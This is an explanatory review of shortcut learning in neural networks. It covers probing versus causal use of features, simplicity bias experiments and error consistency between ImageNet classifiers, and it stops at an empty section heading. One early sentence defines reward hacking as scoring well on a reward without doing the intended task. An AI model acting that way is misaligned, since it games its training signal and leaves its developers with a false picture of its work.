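# Do Independently Trained Models Learn the Same Shortcut Features, and Does That Make Their Failures Predictable?

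## Shortcut features and what it means for two models to share one

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to solve its training task with a rule other than the one its designers intended. The unintended rule works on the training data and usually on similar test data, so the problem appears only when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named the phenomenon and collected cases of it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In one case, a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, the network could guess the diagnosis fairly well from the hospital alone.

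Many developers now train models on similar data by similar methods, so their models may learn the same shortcuts. If they do, a failure in one model might help predict failures in others. But "the same shortcut" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often weak evidence for another.

A feature is any property a model could extract from an input that might bear on the answer, such as the colour of a digit or the grass behind a cow. The core feature is the property the designers intended the model to use. A shortcut feature predicts the right answer in training but not under the conditions the designers care about. For example, many image classifiers rely on surface texture where people rely on shape. The equivalent in systems that learn from rewards is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing the intended task.

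Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from other decision rules (mappings from inputs to outputs) by the data on which they work. Most rules do not fit the training examples. Some fit those examples but fail on new ones drawn in the same way, which is ordinary overfitting. The rules that also work on the new examples include both the intended rule and the shortcuts. More testing on in-distribution data (inputs drawn like the training data) cannot separate these, so out-of-distribution data (inputs drawn differently) is needed. In one example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance once position no longer matched the label. The network had learned to use position, and the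 training pictures contained no information that could favour shape instead.

Whether a feature counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The water in the background is a shortcut if the task is to classify the birds by their bodies, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the water is the relevant feature and the bird's body is the distraction. Older names for the problem include "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to understand speech but was responding to its questioners' faces. The main one is "spurious correlation", which *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats as nearly a synonym of "shortcut".

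In statistics, "spurious" means non-causal, but when Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed the machine-learning literature in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, they found very few papers that relied on a causal definition. Researchers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, would not generalise, was not what a human would use, or caused social harm. A correlation can meet one of these criteria and fail another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also distinguishes spurious correlations, which are in the data, from shortcuts, which arise only when a model relies on such a correlation. Two models trained on the same photographs are therefore exposed to the same spurious correlations, but whether both will rely on them is an open question.

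The answer depends partly on inductive bias, the sum of the assumptions that make some rules easier for a model to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to the training data, the loss function (the score that training tries to reduce), the optimisation method and the architecture (the layout of the network). The stars and moons example shows how much architecture can matter. Its network was fully connected, with a separate weight for every position in the picture. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, could not have used the position shortcut. Chance also plays a part, because a training run begins from random weights and processes its examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes those random choices, so two runs that differ only in seed are the closest thing machine learning has to repeating an experiment.

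### Three invented digit classifiers

Suppose a developer wants to tell handwritten threes from eights. In the training images, every three happens to be red and every eight green, so colour identifies the digit as reliably as shape does. The developer trains three classifiers, A, B and C, and all three score 100% on 100 new images with the same colouring.

The developer then prepares 100 conflict items, 50 red eights and 50 green threes. C gets them all right, while A and B get them all wrong because they answer by colour. The ordinary test could not have revealed this difference, since the two rules always give the same answer on red threes and green eights.

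The conflict items form a diagnostic set, which consists of test inputs on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. Image researchers build such sets from cue-conflict pictures, such as a cat with the texture of an elephant. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the broader term "stress test" for any evaluation on inputs designed to expose how a model behaves. It calls a stress test a "contrastive evaluation" if it compares a model's outputs on altered versions of one input, such as the same eight in green and in red. For all of these tests, someone has to suspect a specific shortcut, such as colour, before they can build the inputs that test for it.

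The invented digits resemble Colored MNIST, a benchmark used in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), in which red or green ink is correlated with the label of a handwritten digit. In Colored MNIST, the colour predicts the label better than the digit does, so a method that only minimises training error will tend to exploit colour. In the invented data, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so only inductive bias and chance can make a run favour one over the other.

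### Four things "the same shortcut" can mean

It helps to add two more invented classifiers, D and E, which also score 100% on the ordinary test. Wrong answers are marked.

| Classifier | Rule | Red eight | Green three | Blue eight | Blue three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red means three, any other colour means eight | three (wrong) | eight (wrong) | eight | eight (wrong) |
| B | green means eight, any other colour means three | three (wrong) | eight (wrong) | three (wrong) | three |
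| C | shape only | eight | three | eight | three |
| D | red means three, otherwise shape | three (wrong) | three | eight | three |
| E | green means eight, otherwise shape | eight | eight (wrong) | eight | three |

The weakest thing two models can share is an encoded feature. A model encodes a feature if an observer can read the feature from the model's internal activity. For each input, this activity is a long list of numbers called the model's representation of the input. Observers usually read it with a probe, a second classifier trained to predict some property from the first model's representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). To find out whether C encodes colour, the developer would record C's representations of a few thousand digits in mixed colours, train a probe to name each digit's colour, and test it on digits it wasn't trained on. The probe may well succeed, because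 C receives coloured pixels and nothing in its training forces it to discard the colour. So A and C can both encode colour, even though recolouring a digit changes only A's answer.

A model can encode a feature without using it. It uses a feature if changing the feature changes the model's output. With digits, researchers can test this by recolouring the image, keeping the shape the same, and checking whether the answer changes. When they can't edit the input so cleanly, they intervene on the model's internal activity instead. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) find the directions in a representation from which a linear probe can read some property, delete them until no such probe beats a trivial guess, and check whether the model now does its own task worse. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions. Deleting information about parts of speech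 made the language model BERT much worse at predicting words. Deleting information about where phrases begin and end did not, although probes had read it easily.

Cases like this are not rare. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) presents a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, plays no causal role. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts objects in an image and found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can read and what the network uses. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, yet replacing those parts with ones from an image with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the same swap changed the answer, though probes recovered the count poorly. A weak probe result is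 therefore poor evidence that the network does not use a feature.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report something similar in a larger language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They listed the internal features that a truthfulness probe weighted most heavily. Few of these were among the features to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped many more answers than removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, treat activity as representing something only insofar as an observer can read the content from it and intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way.

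Suppose tests show that two models both use colour. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) offers a definition for comparing them. Two models are "mechanistically similar" if, when one attribute of the inputs is altered at a time, such as shape or background, the same alterations leave each model's loss no higher than before. On the invented training images, changing the shapes does not raise A's loss and changing the colours does not raise C's, so the definition correctly separates them. D and E count as similar because changing either the colours or the shapes raises the loss of both. But D fails on red eights and E on green threes, so each gets half of the conflict items wrong and they never fail on the same one. The definition covers which features affect a model's loss, but not how the model combines them.

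Comparing errors directly means giving both models the same items and noting which ones each gets wrong. Two unrelated models that each get 90 of 100 items right will agree on about 82 of them by chance, where agreeing means that both are right or both are wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) therefore measures error consistency, the agreement beyond what the two accuracies alone would produce. The conflict items alone can't show this for A and B, because two models that are always wrong must agree. Pooling those items with the 100 ordinary ones makes the comparison informative. A and B are then each right half the time, so they would agree on about 100 of the 200 items by chance, but they agree on all 200.

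Shared errors don't prove that two models share a shortcut. Two classifiers that both rely on shape may misclassify the same smudged digits because those digits are hard to read.

Perfect agreement on one set of items also doesn't guarantee that two models will follow the same rule on new inputs. Suppose A and B have agreed on every red and green digit, but when shown blue digits, A calls them all eights and B calls them all threes. Both models were using colour, but A's rule was that red digits are threes and all others are eights, while B's was that green digits are eights and all others are threes. No red or green image could have revealed the difference. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note that high agreement may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that out-of-distribution inputs tend to amplify the differences between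 models. Testing whether two models follow the same rule therefore requires inputs that vary in ways the earlier tests did not. Such tests can provide strong evidence, but no finite number of them can prove that the rules are the same. Even models that behave identically may work differently inside, just as two sorting programs can return the same list by different steps, but this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict their behaviour.

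### Two questions

D'Amour and colleagues describe two cases with opposite implications for how reliably separate training runs share a shortcut, in any of these senses. In the first, the training data favour the shortcut because a model cannot reach the best possible score without it. Any competent run should then find it, and identically trained models should show the same defects. In the second, many different rules score equally well and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily, as with the invented digits. They call such a training process underspecified, and its failures can vary from run to run. A high rate of agreement would still need explaining, because "independently trained" is a matter of degree. Two models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text, or on the outputs of the same older model, which can make them agree where truly separate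 runs would not.

Which sense of sharing must hold before one model can be used to predict another depends on what the person wants to know. Suppose a tester has studied A thoroughly and must now predict how a new classifier, F, will behave. If F merely encodes colour, it could still behave like C. If F uses colour, the tester knows that red eights and green threes are worth trying, but cannot tell from A's record which of them F will get wrong. If A and F make the same errors on a sample of such items, that supports a forecast about more items of the same kind. A forecast about blue digits also requires F to follow A's rule on inputs that nobody has yet shown to F. Researchers need this more demanding kind of sharing when they study a smaller or earlier system, a proxy model, to predict how a more capable one will behave in situations its developers never tested.

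## Why networks prefer some features: controlled experiments and explanations

If training led every network to use the same feature, a tester who had studied classifier A would already know a lot about F. When researchers train real networks on data where either of two features could predict the label, like colour and shape in the invented digits, the networks rely much more on one than the other, and different networks often rely on the same one.

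Two properties help explain which features a network prefers. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the correct answer in the training data. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from its input, regardless of how predictive it is. In the invented digits, colour and shape are equally predictive, but colour is more available because a model can detect it from one pixel of ink, whereas it must compare many pixels to identify shape. Nobody knows the predictivity of every feature in natural photographs, so most of the evidence comes from artificial datasets whose makers set the predictivity themselves.

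### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen (*What shapes feature representations?*, 2020) generated images of objects that each had one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. They trained two convolutional networks on these images: AlexNet and ResNet-50, which is much deeper and has residual connections that add the input of a block of layers to its output. In one version, colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly and texture was irrelevant, while in another, shape and texture were predictive and colour was irrelevant. After training, they froze each network and tried to read the features from its upper layers with linear probes, using images in which the features varied independently.

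One feature of each pair was always much easier to decode than the other. Both architectures favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Training could even make the less favoured feature harder to decode. Probes decoded shape less accurately from an AlexNet trained on the colour-and-shape task than from an untrained AlexNet, although shape predicted every label.

The order was the same in untrained networks with random weights, where colour was the easiest of the three features to read, followed by shape and then texture. Hermann and Lampinen therefore suggest that examining an untrained network is a quick way to guess which features it will use once trained. Their image experiments support this only partly, because probes show what a network encodes, and the experiments did not test whether recolouring the objects changed the networks' answers.

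A further experiment did test which feature networks used. Each input was a string of 32 binary digits that contained an easy feature and a hard one. A network could compute the easy feature from a weighted sum of the digits. The hard feature was the XOR ("exclusive or") of two particular digits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Neither digit alone carries any information about the XOR, so a network has to combine them nonlinearly. In training, the XOR matched the label 90% of the time, while Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy feature matched it from 50% to 100%. They then tested each network on data in which only one of the features still predicted the label.

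The networks relied on the XOR when the easy feature predicted the label poorly. But once the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, they preferred it, even though the XOR matched it more often. The order of learning may help explain why. Even when the easy feature matched only 65% of labels, the networks learned it first. Their reliance on it then fell as they learned the XOR, but never to zero.

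Easy features also made separate runs more alike. Hermann and Lampinen measured how much each network's internal activity differed between every pair of inputs, then correlated these differences across two networks. The correlation averaged 0.408 for networks trained to classify texture, the hardest of the three visual features, and 0.624 for networks trained to classify shape. Untrained networks averaged 0.619, so a correlation of that size does not show that two networks have learned the same thing. In the binary task, networks trained with a perfectly predictive easy feature were much more alike than networks trained with only the XOR feature.

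Hard features allow more variety because there are more ways to compute them. A network can compute XOR with one unit that detects "both digits are 1" and another that detects "at least one digit is 1". It can also use one unit that detects "only the first digit is 1" and another that detects "only the second digit is 1". The two designs give identical answers, yet the correlation between their lists is −0.8.

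### Three architectures and four cues

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) widened the choice to four cues and directly tested which ones networks use. Their images showed simple objects that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. In training, each of three classes had its own colour, size, shape and orientation, so a network could score 100% using any one of these cues. They call this a diagonal dataset because the training images occupy only the diagonal of a grid of, say, colour against shape.

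The test images came from the whole grid. The cues disagree off the diagonal. For example, a small blue triangle might have the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3, so the network's answer shows which cue it used. Scimeca and colleagues counted how often each network's answers matched each cue's class. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue, because each other cue agrees with colour in a third of the combinations.

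They trained a fully connected network, a small residual network (ResNet20), and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. They trained each from ten random initializations, and the results varied little between them. All three architectures scored near 100% for colour. In the fully connected network and the transformer, the other cues scored at the 33.3% floor. ResNet20 had a weaker colour bias and also used size, shape and orientation somewhat, in that order. When colour was no longer a predictive cue, the networks favoured size.

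Scimeca and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of faces, using ethnicity, gender and age as the cues. There were two classes, so chance accuracy was 50%. All three architectures favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated as colour had. None of the three cues explained why the networks scored 100% on faces like those in training, so the networks were probably using another cue that nobody had labelled.

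The results on coloured objects are good evidence that networks with little in common can come to use the same feature. They are also an easy case, since the networks preferred colour much more strongly than the other cues. On the faces, where preferences were closer, the order of preference was the same across architectures, but the networks may have relied mainly on a feature outside that ranking.

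### Why simple cues might win

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to settle on simple rules. Scimeca and colleagues explain it by how many solutions use each feature. Many different settings of a network's weights fit the diagonal dataset perfectly. If most of them use colour, training from a random start will probably end at one that does.

Nobody can count the points, so the researchers took two indirect measurements on ResNet20. First, they took networks that already used a particular cue, shifted their weights at random and trained them again. Networks that used colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that used shape, size or orientation drifted towards colour as the shifts grew. Second, they traced a path of near-perfect solutions from a network that used colour to one that used orientation, and the solutions used colour until close to the orientation end.

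Colour solutions may be so common because colour is a simple cue. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a rule f is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Earlier theory holds that random weights produce f with a probability of at most about 2^(−aK(f)+b), where a and b are constants and a is positive, so each extra bit of complexity lowers this upper limit by a fixed factor. Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, so Scimeca and colleagues instead counted the weights in the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn a cue with less than 1% training error.

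| Cue | Order of preference | Weights needed to learn it | Order of resistance to shifted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1,200 | 1 |
| Size | 2 | 4,600 | 3 |
| Shape | 3 | 17,600 | 2 |
| Orientation | 4 | more than 273,000 | 4 |

The order of preference matches the order of complexity exactly. Four cues can be ranked in 24 ways, so the match is unlikely to be chance. The order of resistance to shifted weights fits slightly less well because shape and size are swapped.

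These estimates support the explanation but do not establish it. They come from one family of networks, so they cannot show that colour is also the simplest cue for transformers, even though transformers prefer it. They cover the artificial objects but not the faces. The formula gives only an upper limit on how often a rule appears among random weights, so complex rules must be rare, but a particular simple rule could be rare too. It also describes randomly chosen weights, whereas training adjusts weights step by step to reduce the loss. Some evidence suggests that this difference does not matter much. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports that Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would produce each rule, and that these estimates correlated well with how often ordinary training found it.

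### When availability outweighs predictivity

In the diagonal dataset every cue was perfectly predictive. Hermann and colleagues wanted to know how much predictivity a network would give up for a more available feature, so they built a generator that sets predictivity and availability separately.

The generator picks a label y, which is +1 or −1, then draws two numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Both come from normal distributions with variance 1, with means yμ_s and yμ_c, and within each class they have a correlation of 0.6. The sign of each number predicts the label, and the feature's predictivity is the probability that this prediction is right. A larger μ moves the two classes further apart, which raises predictivity. A predictivity of 0.85 requires a μ of about 1.04, and 0.90 requires about 1.28.

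Next, the generator hides both numbers in an input vector x with 100 entries:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random unit vectors. The amplifications α_s and α_c make a feature larger in the input without making it more informative. The generator can also make a feature less available by nesting, which passes the feature's part of the input through several layers of a random nonlinear network that a model must then undo.

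To find out what a trained network uses, Hermann and colleagues give it 900 inputs that cover all combinations of z_s and z_c evenly. With the network's answers ŷ coded as 0 or 1, its reliance on the shortcut is

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| ),

where n is the number of inputs. A network that uses only the shortcut scores +1, and one that uses only the core feature scores −1. Since the shortcut carries real information about the label, even an ideal classifier should use it a little. They therefore define shortcut bias as the network's reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier.

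Suppose the core feature has a predictivity of 0.90 and the shortcut 0.85, and the shortcut is 64 times more amplified. The optimal classifier divides out the amplification and gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. It gets 90.7% of labels right, barely more than the 90% it would get from the core feature alone, and its reliance is about −0.67. A network that used both features equally would have a reliance of 0 and so a shortcut bias of about 0.67. A positive bias therefore means that a network uses the shortcut more than the data justify, but not necessarily more than it uses the core feature.

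Hermann and colleagues found a positive bias at this setting, and it grew as they added layers to the network. With enough amplification, networks could prefer a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature. Nonlinearity mattered as well. When they set both predictivities to 0.90 and amplified the shortcut 32 times, networks with either of two common nonlinear units, ReLU and tanh, were more biased than otherwise identical linear networks. (A ReLU outputs 0 for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged.)

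They explain the effect of nonlinearity by approximating the training of a very wide network as kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input from the training answers, weighted by a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The network's architecture determines this measure, called the neural tangent kernel. On the generator's data, the kernel of a linear network yields only one useful function, a weighted sum of the two features. The kernel of a ReLU network yields a second, which depends on the length of the input vector and the square of a cosine. A strongly amplified feature largely determines that length.

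Hermann and colleagues compare how much the predictions depend on each feature by rescaling one feature at a time by a tiny amount and calculating the effect. In the linear network, both features have equal effects, whatever their amplifications. In the ReLU network, the effects are equal up to the eighth derivative and differ at the ninth, where the feature with the larger value of αμ has the larger effect. If two features are equally predictive, the more amplified one therefore always has the larger effect. When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 and the core feature's is 0.90, the shortcut has the larger effect once it is about 1.24 times as amplified as the core feature, a threshold far below the amplification ratio of 64.

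The proof covers very wide two-layer networks, assumes that the examples of each class lie close together, and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. It shows which feature the network prefers but not how strongly. It also doesn't explain the effect of depth. Perhaps each extra nonlinear layer repeats the distortion, but the evidence on depth is purely experimental.

The effect also appears in images. When the colour of a circle and the colour of a square both predicted the label, a ResNet-18 was biased towards a circle with four times the square's area, even when the circle was less predictive. On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, ResNet-18 networks used the background more than an optimal classifier would. Hermann and colleagues could reduce this reliance by making the bird larger, cutting patches out of the background or turning the background grey. These changes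 did not affect how well the background predicted the label, so its availability must have been part of the cause.

### How a shortcut can block a harder feature

When one feature is much simpler than the others, networks may ignore the others altogether. One task in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. Every 0 comes with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half of the image is enough to identify the class. The networks used only the digit. In this task and several artificial ones, the networks were reduced to guessing when the simplest feature was scrambled, but still classified perfectly when all the complex features were scrambled. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

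The networks still encode the photograph. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the task with digits and photographs and finds that the highest-ranked components in a spectral analysis of the trained networks respond to the photograph.

Several proofs show why simple features can have this advantage. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) prove that when a straight boundary can separate the data, a network with one hidden layer will depend mainly on the direction across that boundary, however many complex features are also present. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extends the theory to some data that no straight boundary can separate, and raises the possibility that training to a very small loss strengthens the bias.

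In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow training from start to finish. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The XOR of the first two determines the label. The third is the shortcut, which agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, and the rest are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. Here, each step uses a new batch.

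All the weights start small, but the shortcut's weights soon grow exponentially because the shortcut correlates directly with the label. The weights for the XOR grow too, but the shortcut's weights start ahead by a factor of about √d. Before long, the network classifies nearly all the examples correctly and confidently from the shortcut alone. Such examples hardly change the network's weights, so the stronger the shortcut becomes, the more slowly the XOR weights grow.

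LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on the others. This happens even with enough examples that the network would learn the XOR if there were no shortcut. The result holds with probability close to 1 over the random starting weights and random training data, so almost every seed in this setting leads to the same shortcut.

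The proof holds only if examples that contradict the shortcut are extremely rare, with their share λ shrinking faster than 1/log(d) as the input length d grows. If λ stays constant, the network may recover. In simulations with 100-number inputs, some units picked up the XOR later in training, while others kept the shortcut. For constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only an idealised calculation for a single unit, in which the XOR weight grows at a rate of 2λ(1−λ) log((1−λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.40 when 10% of examples contradict the shortcut and about 0.09 when 1% do, so rarer counterexamples can delay recovery considerably.

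### When networks abandon a shortcut

If a network can move from a simple feature to a harder one, the feature it uses depends partly on when training stops and on how much data there is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict the amount of data at which the change occurs. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule p has a fixed cost L(p), the number of bits needed to describe it, and an additional cost D(p) for every example, which reflects how imperfectly it predicts the label. With N examples, the best rule is the one that minimises

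L(p) + N × D(p).

A simple shortcut takes fewer bits to describe than a more complex rule, but it uses more bits per example. If the shape of a digit takes 900 more bits to describe than its colour but uses 0.3 fewer bits per example, colour is the better rule up to 3,000 examples, and shape is better beyond that.

To measure L(p), Marty and colleagues train networks on data in which only one feature predicts the label, then add up the extra errors the networks make before learning it. A feature is simple by this measure if a network can learn it from few examples. They avoid circularity by measuring each feature separately and then using those measurements to predict what will happen when the features compete. On coloured digits, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

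More data did not always help. In another version of the task, the images also had watermarks, which predicted the label better than shape did, but only if the network had memorised many patterns. As the data increased, the networks switched from shape to the watermarks. The theory predicts abrupt switches because it assumes that each rule uses a separate feature, but real networks go through a stage of using both.

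Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, offer another explanation, based on the length of training and on weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every step. They assume that the training data can be fitted both by shortcut solutions and by structured solutions, which use the intended structure. They also assume that the shortcut solutions have larger weights and that training reaches a shortcut solution first. Weight decay then gradually pulls the network towards the structured solutions. The time this takes is proportional to (1/γ) log(V_sc/V_st), where γ is the rate of shrinkage and V_sc and V_st are the sums of squared weights in the shortcut and structured solutions. The theory predicts that shortcuts persist under weak weight decay and give way after a delay under moderate weight decay, while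 very strong weight decay prevents learning.

The experiments only partly support this. Truong and Truong added a coloured border indicating the class to photographs of ten kinds of object. A small convolutional network classified 78% of borderless photographs correctly when the border had been right half the time in training, but only 10%, the rate expected from guessing, when it had always been right. Almost any theory of shortcuts would lead us to expect this pattern. The more specific prediction, that halving the weight decay should double the delay, failed on these images. The prediction that moderate weight decay works best also failed for the small network, which classified 58–69% of borderless photographs correctly under weak weight decay and 55–58% under moderate. It held for a ResNet-18, which reached 78% under moderate weight decay and 74–75% when the decay was weaker or stronger.

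Moderate weight decay did not improve accuracy on the worst-performing groups of bird or face photographs. Truong and Truong attribute this to the lack of a clear separation in weight size between the two kinds of solution. The theory is also inconsistent, because its formal definition gives shortcut solutions the larger weights, while part of its argument for why training reaches them first relies on their having the smaller ones. For now, the account is better treated as a hypothesis about some artificial tasks than as a general law.

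### Does every model pick the same feature?

Even if models always learned the simplest feature, they would learn the same one only if the same feature were simplest for all of them. Which feature is simplest depends partly on architecture, as the stars and moons example showed. Marty and colleagues account for this in their theory by making the penalty L(p) specific to the learner, and they expect earlier training on other data to lower it for some complex features. Researchers also define "simple" in different ways. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several definitions that are not equivalent, so they may rank features differently.

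A network's components also affect the strength of the bias. *SimBa* (2024) reviews research indicating that ReLU units, residual connections and normalisation layers all encourage simpler functions. Two architectures could therefore share the same simplest feature but differ in how strongly they favour it.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested network architectures on images of objects that varied in colour, texture and shape. They trained each network to classify all three properties, so that learning one could not replace learning another, and measured how much of the variation in the network's internal activity each property explained. Convolutional networks without residual connections represented colour most strongly, whereas ResNets represented shape most strongly. Yet both learned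 colour fastest and shape slowest.

This result concerns how networks encode features, not which shortcut they would choose. If anything, both architectures learned the features in the same order, which suggests that both might choose colour. But the result weakens the inference that a network prefers the features probes read most easily. The difference between architectures also disappeared when the images contained three objects and each property had only two possible values. ResNets then represented colour and texture more strongly than shape, as the other networks did. In simpler networks, features that were common in the training data accounted for more of the internal activity than equally difficult but rare ones, although the networks' outputs were perfectly accurate for both.

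The influence of frequency suggests another explanation for the whole pattern. *Position* (2026), an essay on the study of training, reviews evidence that networks learn simple statistics of the data, such as the average of each class, before more complicated ones. It then raises the possibility that networks are biased towards whatever occurs disproportionately often, rather than towards simplicity itself, and that simple patterns happen to be common in nature or in the data people collect. If so, models trained on similar data would tend to share shortcuts, but a model trained on data with different regularities could learn different shortcuts, even with the same architecture.

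Another weakness of the evidence is that the artificial tasks contain few features, in most cases between two and four. These features often differ greatly in how easy they are to learn. For example, the smallest network that could learn size had almost four times as many weights as the smallest that could learn colour. With such a large difference, small variations between training runs are unlikely to change which feature a network prefers. A natural photograph contains many more features, and several may be about equally available and predictive. Which of these a network uses could then depend on the random seed, even if the underlying bias stayed the same. The unexplained cue in the faces also shows how easily researchers can overlook a feature.

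Which feature a network uses may also depend on decisions that developers make for other reasons. In some tasks, the network's depth and the amount of weight decay change which rule is simplest, and image classifiers with different architectures vary in how much they rely on texture. The amount of training data matters too. Two companies' models with the same simplicity bias can use different features if only one was trained on enough examples to favor the harder rule.

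## Which shortcuts image classifiers of different architectures share

Researchers study shortcuts in natural photographs by comparing trained classifiers. Most of these comparisons use networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes such as "hummingbird" and "freight car". These networks have usually learned from the same photographs and labels, so agreement between them is better evidence about the effect of architecture than about fully independent training.

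### Texture and background

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues showed people and four convolutional networks cue-conflict pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50 about 22%. All four networks chose texture more often than shape.

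In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto the backgrounds of other photographs. Networks classified the resulting images less accurately, and they could often guess the class from the background alone. More accurate networks tended to depend less on backgrounds.

Transformers also learn shortcuts. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on nine broad ImageNet classes, using objects alone in one run and adding backgrounds, watermarks or both in others. They then tested the models on objects with random backgrounds. Training with backgrounds gave the worst results, while training with watermarks did much less harm. Training with both gave results in between, so a model's reliance on one shortcut can depend on which others are present.

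### How often networks fail on the same pictures

Two networks can rely on texture equally often and still fail on different pictures. Error consistency can detect this because it compares their errors item by item. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of two models, and let c_obs be the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, this share would be about

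c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency, written κ, is the excess agreement divided by the largest excess possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A κ of 0 means the models agree only as often as expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they get exactly the same pictures right and wrong. For example, two models that each get 90 of 100 pictures right would agree on 82 by chance, with both right on 81 and both wrong on one. If they actually agree on 90, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Both are then wrong on five pictures, so they share half of their errors, compared with a tenth by chance.

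In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues calculated κ for sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and for ten people, using cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes. On all three, the networks agreed with one another more than the people agreed with one another. The highest score, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which belong to different families and have 121 and 18 layers. Networks from the same family agreed somewhat more on average, but agreement across families was also high.

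Agreement between networks and people was much lower. On the cue-conflict pictures, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the primate visual system, had a similarly low κ with people (0.066) but a much higher one with ResNet-50 (0.711).

Differences in accuracy probably explain part of this gap. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) discusses how the two accuracies limit how high κ can go. In the silhouette test, people were right 75% of the time on average and the networks 54%. For a person and a network with those accuracies, κ could not exceed 0.56, even if the network failed on every silhouette the person missed. The limit is lower still on cue-conflict pictures if people answer mostly by shape and networks mostly by texture, because texture answers count as errors. The high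 agreement between networks is therefore firmer evidence than the low agreement with people.

Error consistency also counts two models as agreeing on an item even when they give different wrong answers, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. If one network calls a cat an elephant and another calls it a car, they may be using different cues.

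Newer models still make different errors from people. *LAION-C* (2025), a test for vision models trained on web images, reports a κ of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. These scores are higher than ResNet-50's 0.068, but they come from different images, so the gap does not show how much models have improved.

### Shortcuts found in one classifier

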